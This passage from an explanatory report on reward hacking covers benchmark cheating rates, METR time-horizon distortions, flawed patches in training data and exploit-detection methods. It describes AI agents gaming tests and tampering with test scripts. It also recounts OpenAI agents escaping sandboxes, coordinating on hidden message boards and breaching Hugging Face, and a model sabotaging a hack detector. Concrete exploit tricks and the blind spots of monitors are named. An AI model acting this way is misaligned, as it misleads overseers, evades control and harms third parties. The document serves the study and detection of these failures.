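| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Within one family, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Such large differences between companies are hard to explain by capability alone, and they fit Thaman's finding that training after pretraining matters a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute's cheating rates for five models in July 2026 also fit that finding. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the institute attributes those rates largely to training methods and not only to capability.

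The small differences at the top of the table mean little. Each model makes 125 attempts, five in each of 25 scenarios, so a single cheat amounts to 0.8 percent. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true cheating rate of 3 percent would record one cheat or none in about 11 percent of such tests. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, wide but well below the rates at the bottom of the table.

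Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so they do not end up in training data.

The tasks also cover behaviour that isn't usually called reward hacking. Beam's developers say a model can complete each task honestly or by crossing a declared line, such as shipping insecure code or harming third parties through a shared service. In 6 of 44 runs, Beam copied an insecure fix from an internal forum because it passed the tests, which is an exploit in the usual sense. Deleting another team's file is closer to carelessness or trespass. A low score is a good sign for both kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't show how a model would treat a badly written unit test.

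### Fewer exploits, or fewer that anyone recognises?

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) introduced the December finding to TechRadar's readers by asking, "The end of reward hacking?" The answer depends partly on how many exploits the tests can detect.

The measured rate of exploit use is the true rate multiplied by the share of exploits that the evaluator recognises. Suppose an older model and a newer one both use exploits in 10 percent of their attempts. If the evaluator recognises 80 percent of the older model's exploits but only 40 percent of the newer model's, the measured rate falls from 8 to 4 percent even though the true rate is unchanged. The evaluator might miss more of the newer model's exploits because nobody has seen that kind before, even if the model isn't hiding them.

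Some benchmarks are more exposed to this error than others. When designers plant a known shortcut in a task, software can usually detect whether the model took it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does this, so its results do not depend on a person or an LLM judge spotting the exploit. But this method only detects exploits that the designers thought of. A model whose developer trained it to avoid the planted type could ignore all of them and still use an exploit that neither the developer nor the benchmark's designers had imagined.

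Thaman's rules have a related weakness. Thaman checked them by reading 50 runs that the rules had flagged and 50 that they had not. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But with a sample of only 50, as many as 6 percent of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which is about the overall rate the benchmark found before the shortcuts were closed. Thaman also warns that the rules may not catch new strategies from future models.

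Estimates can be too low. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1 percent of passes that involved cheating with earlier audits of hacking challenges, one of which found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and another in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. Those audits covered other models and test conditions, so the gap does not show how much they missed, but it does show that a low rate in one audit is weak evidence that the next will find a low rate too.

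OpenAI's numbers are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover more than reward hacking, and they exclude anything the monitor missed. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the company's alignment results can show. Critics doubt that OpenAI could have corrected serious reward hacking between the two releases, which were less than two months apart, especially if it trained both models in similar ways. Their doubt is a reason to want more evidence, but it is only an inference from the timing.

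The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models probably use fewer exploits of familiar kinds. All the models faced the same scenarios, and the gap between these models and some of their rivals is too large to be due to chance. This evidence doesn't show whether they also use fewer exploits that their designers haven't foreseen, which human reviewers are most likely to miss.

### Is it the same skill as finding security flaws?

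Some exploits are security attacks in the ordinary sense. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off workspace meant to contain them, to attack Hugging Face. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board they were not supposed to have, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. Getting around a scorer and breaking into a server both involve reading code for what it allows rather than what its author intended.

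Other exploits require no understanding of software. A model can pad its answers with caveats, or learn that a reward favours the word "goblin". A model can also become better at breaking into systems while misbehaving less. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on attacking real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that flags for serious misbehaviour fell by about half from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

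Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be very good at attacking software, although Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train the model for this. One argument is that training taught the skill by accident, by rewarding the model for getting around restrictions in its training environments. Anthropic has not published the number of training episodes, but outside estimates are 100 million or more. At 100 million, the rates Anthropic reported would amount to about 10,000 successful downloads past network restrictions and 200,000 cases in which the model gave itself extra access. If many of these earned a reward, the model had a lot of practice. On this view, Mythos would have been noticeably worse at attacking software if its training environments had not had such holes.

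Objectors reply that the model may have learned very little from this practice. Training environments resemble one another, so it could have repeated a few simple tricks thousands of times and become more willing to break restrictions without becoming more skilled at it. Defenders of the argument answer that developers tend to fix a flaw once they find it, so continued success would have required new methods. The published rates can't settle this, because they combine episodes from different stages of training and do not show how varied the methods were.

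Another objection is that a model's general programming ability is enough to explain its skill at attacking software. Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and the model still came close to Claude Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, though it remained far behind at turning them into working attacks. Yet Anthropic reports that, in internal use, Opus 5 gets round restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 does. Apparently, two models can be similarly willing to break rules even when one is much better at attacking systems. That weakens the case for a single skill, although behaviour in internal use doesn't show how often either model practised during training.

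## What happens when an overlooked exploit stays in place?

When reviewers miss an exploit, evaluators can misjudge a model's abilities, and developers can end up training other models on its faulty work. Training that rewards exploits may also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the original flaw.

### Scores that depend on how evaluators count cheating

METR summarizes a model's ability as its 50 percent *time horizon*, the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to half. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, so a model with an 11-hour horizon may finish an 11-hour task much faster.

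METR's method fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, H the time horizon and b a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b).

When t equals H, the chance of success is one half.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but this time it also published results under two other rules for counting them.

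| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs. They differ so much because the curve's position depends heavily on the longest tasks, and when METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of those tasks.

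Suppose a model honestly completes 70 percent of four-hour tasks and cheats on another 25 percent, while on 16-hour tasks it honestly completes 40 percent and cheats on 50 percent. If cheating counts as failure, the pass rates are 70 and 40 percent, and the curve of pass rate against task length falls to 50 percent at about 10 hours. If cheating counts as success, the pass rates are 95 and 90 percent. The curve is then so flat that it reaches 50 percent only when extended to about 940 hours, far longer than any task in the set.

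METR does not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures can understate a model's ability, since the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. It can also overstate the model's ability, because any cheat METR failed to detect still counts as a pass. How cheats are counted also affects comparisons between models. Transformer puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but 270 hours would be many times longer.

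METR could not tell from its own main test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the text and could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, but METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

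Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, found a similar problem in SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the company built an agent to read 731 attempts at the benchmark by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The agent saw the task and the transcript but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of the successful attempts. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57 percent of all attempts and in the project's stored history in 9 percent.

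In one case from a related benchmark, an agent was supposed to repair an old bug in jq, a program for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in its workspace, but that copy dated from after the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then removed the project history and blocked network access, except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, a loss of about 100 tasks. The model had originally passed about 637 tasks and had looked up the fix in about 400 of them, or 63 percent. If all the losses came from those 400 tasks, it could do roughly three quarters of them without looking up the fix. The original score was therefore much more misleading about how the model had done the work than about its ability.

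Some of the remaining passes may also rest on fixes the model had memorised in training, which a sealed workspace can't prevent.

Models' scores drop by different amounts, so their ranking changes. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, and the table shows four of them.

| Model and effort setting | Normal workspace | Sealed workspace | Rank of 18, normal | Rank of 18, sealed |
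|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5, which competes with the models it audited, and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor was not only trying to flatter its product, since it also reported that Composer did worst of all in the sealed workspace and lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest fall in the study.

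A bigger weakness is that a model made the judgements behind the 63 percent figure, and Jain doesn't report how often people agreed with the model. The size of the gap also depends on the setup. Cursor found that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, while *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* measured a fall of 6.87 points for the same model after removing only the later commits. The prompt may be one reason for such differences, since Jain mentions that models tried to cheat more often when it told them to keep working without stopping.

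### Wrong fixes in training data

Evaluators can withdraw a misleading score, but an exploit in training data is harder to remove. Developers often collect one model's successful attempts and train another model to imitate them. If a wrong fix passes the tests, the second model learns from it as an example of good work, and repairing the tests later doesn't remove that fix from the data.

Rajan looked for such examples in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its makers had released the 5,016 transcripts they trained it on, all kept because the submitted patch passed the tests. Rajan took one transcript per task from 12 software projects, excluded patches identical to the gold patch, and ran each remaining patch and its gold patch on the same range of inputs. This gave results for 873 patches.

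Of the 873 patches, 530 behaved differently from the gold patch on some input. Most of these differences may not matter, since an issue often leaves details open. The more serious cases were the 169 patches (19.4 percent) that differed on an input the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these 169 and judged 60 (6.9 percent of all 873) to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

Some of the wrong fixes look like deliberate exploits. One patch skipped the exact path that the test checks. Another checked for the random numbers the test would generate and returned answers from a table. Other wrong fixes are ordinary bad work that happened to pass, such as a patch that left a login service no longer requiring a secure connection.

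The 6.9 percent figure depends on one model's judgement, so Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review the same 169 patches without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and marked another 32 as wrong.

| Rule for counting a patch as wrong | Wrong fixes | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviews call it wrong | 56 | 6.4% |
| The first review calls it wrong | 60 | 6.9% |
| At least one review calls it wrong | 92 | 10.5% |

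The range from 6.4 to 10.5 percent therefore reflects disagreement between two models, not sampling error. A third review, by a fresh copy of Opus 5.5, covered 40 of the 169 cases and agreed with each of the earlier reviews on about nine in ten of them. But no person labelled any of the cases, and all the reviewers came from the same company's family of models, so they could all make the same mistakes.

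The true share could also lie outside the range. It could be higher, since the reviewers could only dismiss differences that appeared when the patches ran and would have missed any wrong fix that failed only on untested inputs. The sample also left out patches that matched the gold patch, about 7 percent of those Rajan extracted. If the 12 projects are typical, the share of wrong fixes in all the training data would therefore be slightly lower, but Rajan did not choose the projects at random.

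A second public training set, R2E-Gym, gave a similar result. The first review judged 26 of 485 patches (5.4 percent) to be wrong, and the second confirmed 25 of them. One patch shared a website's cookie with every subdomain, although the relevant setting exists to prevent that.

How much this harms the trained model is unclear. Rajan makes no claim about it but cites a controlled experiment on short programming problems, in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points. A few wrong examples among many good ones may barely affect average skill. But the model could still become worse in particular areas, such as security checks that tests rarely cover, or more likely to cheat, without much change in the average.

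### When cheating in training spreads to other behaviour

The November 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues also addressed that last question. They taught a model several exploits, either through invented documents mixed into its training or through its prompt, and then trained it in real coding environments. One exploit ended the test program early with a signal that every test had passed.

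The researchers also gave the model tests unrelated to the coding tasks. About when it learned to use the exploits regularly, its scores for several kinds of bad behaviour rose, although nothing in the training had rewarded that behaviour. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about harmful goals. In one test, it worked as a coding agent on the project's own software and had to help build a detector for reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs, and its detectors were on average 65 percent as effective as those of a normal model.

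Ordinary safety training afterwards mostly hid the problem rather than solving it. After the researchers trained the model on human preferences using chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who checked only conversations would have thought the training had succeeded.

A further experiment suggests why the behaviour spread. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that exploits were acceptable in this setting, the model used them just as much, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The exploits alone therefore can't explain the spread. The researchers think the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with being a bad actor generally. On this account, when the prompt permits an exploit, using it is no longer evidence of bad character, so the model is less likely to behave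 badly in other ways.

The researchers chose environments in which the exploits they taught would work, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would lead to the same result. The exploits were also blatant, whereas a model that learns to pad its answers with caveats or to keep mentioning goblins might never connect that habit with cheating.

Anthropic has since trained a larger model on 80 of its real environments that its monitoring or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

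In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests. A misconfigured test had given the models internet access, and Anthropic suspects that flawed environments also contributed. In a later follow-up, the company admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### The OpenAI incident as a history of review

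The largest known case is OpenAI's. In July 2026, agents in a test of hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff and monitors had detected earlier signs three times.

The agents were supposed to have no internet access and, in most tasks, no contact with one another. They could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traced the trouble to training tasks that could not be done as set. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, but it left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. More agents found such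 notes and added their own, until they were using the store as a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
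| 5 July | Agents' heavy use had crashed the package store, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The May observation did not reach the leaders responsible for the July response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. Yet the technical report says that responders recognised the board on 27 June, so staff had discovered it twice, the second time only seven days before the crash. Either the information got lost between teams or nobody thought it important enough to pass on.

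The response on 5 July was competent but limited. Staff removed shared passwords, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and told the store's developer about the flaw. They treated the event as a break-in through faulty software and repaired the software. This didn't change the agents' habit of looking for a way round an obstacle, because that habit came from training. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and had a new message board by that evening.

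Over the following days, they entered Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected.

By 19 July, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and this finally set off the security tool. OpenAI reports no alert about the attack on Hugging Face itself. Staff discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of these had been stolen from it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets the agents read inside OpenAI included login details for the security tool.

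### How training had rewarded it

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of training and testing records and found exploits that had earned rewards. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw in this setup, reached the original program and copied it into its submission. Because the submission contained the original program, it was correct, and the agent received the reward.

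Another agent had to publish a post on an imitation social media site so that its "updated" time showed a particular value. The site had no way to set that time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had far more access than it should have, took control of the machine and changed its clock. The post then showed the right time and passed the verifier's check.

Both tasks would have looked reasonable to a reviewer who read only the instruction and the check. In the second, the site was missing a function, which a person could have discovered by trying to do the task. OpenAI says it tries to fix such faults but struggles to ensure that every task is solvable, because it trains at a large scale and its infrastructure often has problems.

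OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the incident, an internal research model it never meant to release. The model had trained during the same weeks that agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI concludes only that the rewards may have contributed. Its evidence supports little more than that, because the company had also trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and either could have had a similar effect. Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments makes it more plausible that rewarded exploits played a role, since it compared the same model before and after, but it tested a different company's model in simulations.

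The hacking test, ExploitGym, recreated the conditions under which the agents had learned to cheat. In each task, the agent must use a named weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text, called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

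### Comparing OpenAI's account with the outside assessment

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

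OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags, so they did not need anyone's answers. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Many had tasks in which using it was impossible, so they looked for ways to make a stolen flag appear legitimate, and hoped that other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer decided. Some also altered parts of their own transcripts in small tests, which METR found easy to spot.

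The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed this simple flaw, and the agents never found out that they could use it. None of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, could have raised their scores.

METR's explanation fits this better, and OpenAI largely accepts it in its shorter account, saying that in many cases agents carried on because of what they believed about the grader. Keeping answers out of reach helps prevent exploits if agents are looking for answers, but does little if they are trying to learn how the scorer works. In that case, it becomes more important to make sure that every task has an honest solution.

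The accounts also differ on how many tasks are impossible. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks are 22 percent of the benchmark, while METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that about 30 to 40 percent can't be solved with the intended weakness. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so an impossible task would have counted as solved if a model got the flag some other way.

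METR's evidence has weaknesses. Its three researchers had too many long transcripts to read in their six days at OpenAI, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. METR caught it making several errors, including missing a large amount of data, and says it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The finding about motives is still fairly secure, because agents stated this aim openly and repeatedly, and the message board shows the same thing.

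OpenAI also limited what the investigators could cover. It set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information, though METR says its report mentions any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled the investigation. METR therefore can't confirm what staff saw in May, why the test continued after 27 June, or that training had rewarded exploits. OpenAI is the only detailed source on these points. It is less likely to have invented its admissions because they are embarrassing, but it could have left out more damaging facts.

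In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. That is hard to accept, because its own timeline shows that all three were present in May. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least then. OpenAI is also inconsistent about whether it should have responded sooner. Its technical report said that the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, while its shorter account, published the same day, said that they should have.

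*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 29 September, which says that two employees had earlier emailed executives because they worried that new models were not being properly monitored during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously. If the report is right, the failure resulted partly from a decision about priorities, and better communication between teams would not have been enough to prevent it.

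OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on this test. It says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after studying the incident and tuning its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour, so they would probably do worse on a new kind. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, the on-call staff had an alert and knew which test had caused it, but let the test continue.

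## How are exploits detected in what a model has done?

After a run, evaluators can look for an exploit in the score, the submitted work, the files the model changed or the transcript. Most exploits show up in only some of these places. Evaluators could detect o3's exploit from the score because its kernel seemed to finish in almost no time, but a program that looks up the test answers gets the same full marks as one that solves the problem. Evaluators therefore use several methods, and people usually read only the runs that at least one method has flagged.

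### Scores that are too good

Sorting runs by score takes almost no effort, but it can miss exploit attempts that don't produce a suspiciously high score. When METR staff read the runs with implausibly high scores on RE-Bench, they found exploits in three groups of tasks. They then read every run in those groups and found far more, because many attempts had failed and left the score unremarkable.

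The rule is useless on tasks scored simply as pass or fail, including many of those in HCAST, METR's other collection, because a successful exploit and an honest solution both score 1. For HCAST, METR instead gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the transcripts and a short prompt to look for cheating, point to the steps involved and estimate the likelihood that the agent had cheated on purpose. Both filters raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose which runs its staff should read.

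In June 2025, METR reported that the two filters found a total of five exploits when used on the same set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New).

| | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Score rule found it | 2 | 1 |
| Score rule missed it | 2 | Unknown |

The overlap allows a rough estimate of the unknown number, by the method biologists use to count the fish in a lake from two catches. The score rule found three exploits, and the monitor also found two of those three. If the three are typical, the monitor catches two thirds of all exploits. It caught four, so the total should be about six:

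N ≈ (3 × 4) / 2 = 6.

On this estimate, both filters missed one exploit.

The calculation assumes that the filters are independent, meaning that the monitor is as likely to catch an exploit the score rule caught as one it missed. This is doubtful, because both filters can easily catch an agent that explains its exploit openly and gets an impossible score, while a failed, unexplained attempt may escape both. If so, the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the estimate is too low. If the filters instead tend to catch different kinds of exploit, the estimate is too high.

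Five exploits are also far too few for a reliable estimate. If the monitor had missed one of the two exploits that both filters found, the estimate would have been 3 × 3 / 1 = 9. If it had caught the one exploit that only the other filter found, the estimate would have been 3 × 5 / 3 = 5. Even if there were 20 exploits in all, two independent filters that caught three and four of them would have at least two in common about 9 percent of the time. METR concluded only that it might have significantly underestimated the number of exploits. It had also hardly tuned the monitor.

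Reading a random sample of unflagged runs is a more direct way to estimate what a filter misses, but the sample must be large. In a trial with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier that looked for exploits in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 requests that METR had sent to the model. OpenAI returned the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 picked at random from the rest. METR staff confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about exploits. Ten random cases are too few to show how much the classifier missed, because even if all ten were clean, up to about 26 percent of the unflagged requests could still have involved an exploit.

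### Held-out tests

A *held-out test* is one that the model cannot see while it works. A program that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests will usually fail it.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests with two other ways of detecting exploits. The numbers here come from the May 2026 version. The researchers gave 154 hard programming-contest problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder containing the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could edit both. The researchers held back 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten tests per problem. A person reviewed every submission that any automatic method flagged.

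The 462 submissions contained 14 confirmed exploits. Nine came from the 27 attempts at problems with faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid answers.

The held-out tests caught half of the exploits. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were exploits, three were partial solutions that worked on many inputs, and four were honest programs (three were too slow, and one overlooked an unusual case). Each honest program failed only one held-out test, so an evaluator who ignored single failures would have avoided these four false alarms but might have missed more exploits.

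Of the seven exploits that the held-out tests missed, three also failed the visible tests, while the other four passed all the tests. Claude, for instance, sometimes hard-coded the answers to a few tests but still failed the others. A search limited to successful runs would miss these failed attempts.

Held-out tests also tend to have the same gaps as the visible tests, since both usually come from one collection. In three further cases, Claude wrote a partial solution that passed every test because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately from exploits, since a partial solution can be an honest best effort. The tasks still fit the definition of hackable, though, because the verifier accepted wrong work.

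### Edited test files

Checking whether the test files have changed is simple and exact, but it doesn't show why the agent changed them. In the same experiment, every file change the check found came with a correct program. Gemini deleted the test script five or six times (the paper gives both numbers), always after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues think training had taught it to clean up files it no longer needed. Gemini also edited the script once to fix input handling it had judged to be wrong, and removed the time limit in the same edit. The researchers counted that edit as an exploit, although the submitted program would have passed the original script.

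The check misses any exploit that doesn't change the original files, such as a lookup table or BenchJack's trick of adding a new settings file next to the tests.

Some benchmarks restore the test files before scoring, so a model's edits to them don't change its score. When CAISI searched its SWE-bench Verified runs, it found eight cases in which o4-mini had edited tests, and none of the edits helped it pass. A check that flags every edit would therefore flag both failed exploits and tidying up, though both may interest a developer who wants to know how a model behaves.

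### LLM judges

Gabor and colleagues also evaluated seven language models as judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude. Each judge saw the problem and the final program, but not the tests or the transcript.

| Judge | False alarms, sound tests | Exploits missed, sound tests | False alarms, faulty tests | Exploits missed, faulty tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
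| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the submissions that were not exploits. By the paper's count, it missed 2 of 12 exploits (16.7 percent), but the paper's detailed results add up to 11 exploits for these two agents, which would make the miss rate 18 percent. With so few cases, neither this difference nor the ranking of the better judges matters much. The comparison also leaves out any exploit that no method flagged, because people did not review all the remaining submissions.

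Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem whose test was incorrect. The agent had written code to satisfy that test, but a judge who couldn't see the test couldn't tell this from an ordinary mistake.

Contest programs are short, and most of the evidence is in the code. METR's tasks are longer, and it found exploits in 18 of GPT-5's 789 runs on them. According to Gabor and colleagues, the judge METR used on these tasks missed 16.7 percent of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of honest runs. At those rates, it would have caught 15 exploits and raised about 35 false alarms, so only about 30 percent of its flags would have been correct.

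LLM judges can do worse than random guessing. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test in which an LLM judge received the task, the transcript and the official result, but no records from the computer that hosted the run. The sample came from 26 tasks and, judging from the percentages, apparently contained 40 exploits and 40 legitimate runs. The judge missed 65 percent of the exploits and flagged 62.5 percent of the legitimate runs, for an accuracy of about 36 percent. Accuracy should have been near 50 percent if the transcripts were merely uninformative, so something in them, or in how the researchers selected them, probably misled the judge.

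*BenchShield* argues that a transcript shows only what an agent attempted. The verifier's code shows which attempts could have changed the result, and the scoring records show whether one did. For example, an agent that searches the disk for an answer file may find nothing, or may find a file that the verifier never uses. A comparison with the gold patch also gives the judge evidence from outside the transcript.

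Cheating is also harder to detect in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred transcripts while building their audit of hacking challenges. They found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked well on short transcripts but missed more cheating in those with over 100 messages. For example, it missed cases where the agent searched the whole disk for the flag at about step 200. The problem was not rare, since the average transcript in their study had 111 messages.

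The pipeline also used a program that scanned every transcript for telltale commands and web searches. It caught signs that the judge had missed, but it also flagged commands that were legitimate parts of an attack on the target. The judge then reviewed each disagreement again, and people decided the remaining cases. If both the judge and the program classified a run as clean, however, the pipeline accepted that verdict automatically. Both could miss an exploit with no telltale pattern in a long transcript, and METR's pair of filters has the same weakness.

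### Telling an exploit from an honest failure

Models fail honestly much more often than they cheat, and an honest failure can look very similar to cheating. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small office task to measure how well monitors tell the two apart. The agent must match orders with delivery records, and it sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that are marked complete. It can raise that score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence.

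A program labels a run by replaying the agent's actions and then undoing only the suspected manipulation, for example by putting the removed orders back on the list. If the score falls, the manipulation had raised it. Three scripted runs with six orders show why this check is needed.

| What the agent did | Displayed score | Orders recorded correctly | Score after undoing the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
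| Recorded all six orders but got three wrong | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Finished three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Finished three orders and removed the other three | 100% | 50% | 50% |

In all three runs, the score overstates the work by the same amount. Held-out tests measure that kind of gap, so they would not distinguish the first run from the other two.

Kezendirane then had monitors judge 60 runs by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B. The runs included 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. One prompt for the monitors listed the two forbidden actions, and the other told them to judge whether the agent had raised the score without making real progress.

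| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, list of forbidden actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, question about effect | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, list of forbidden actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question about effect | 9 | 1 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

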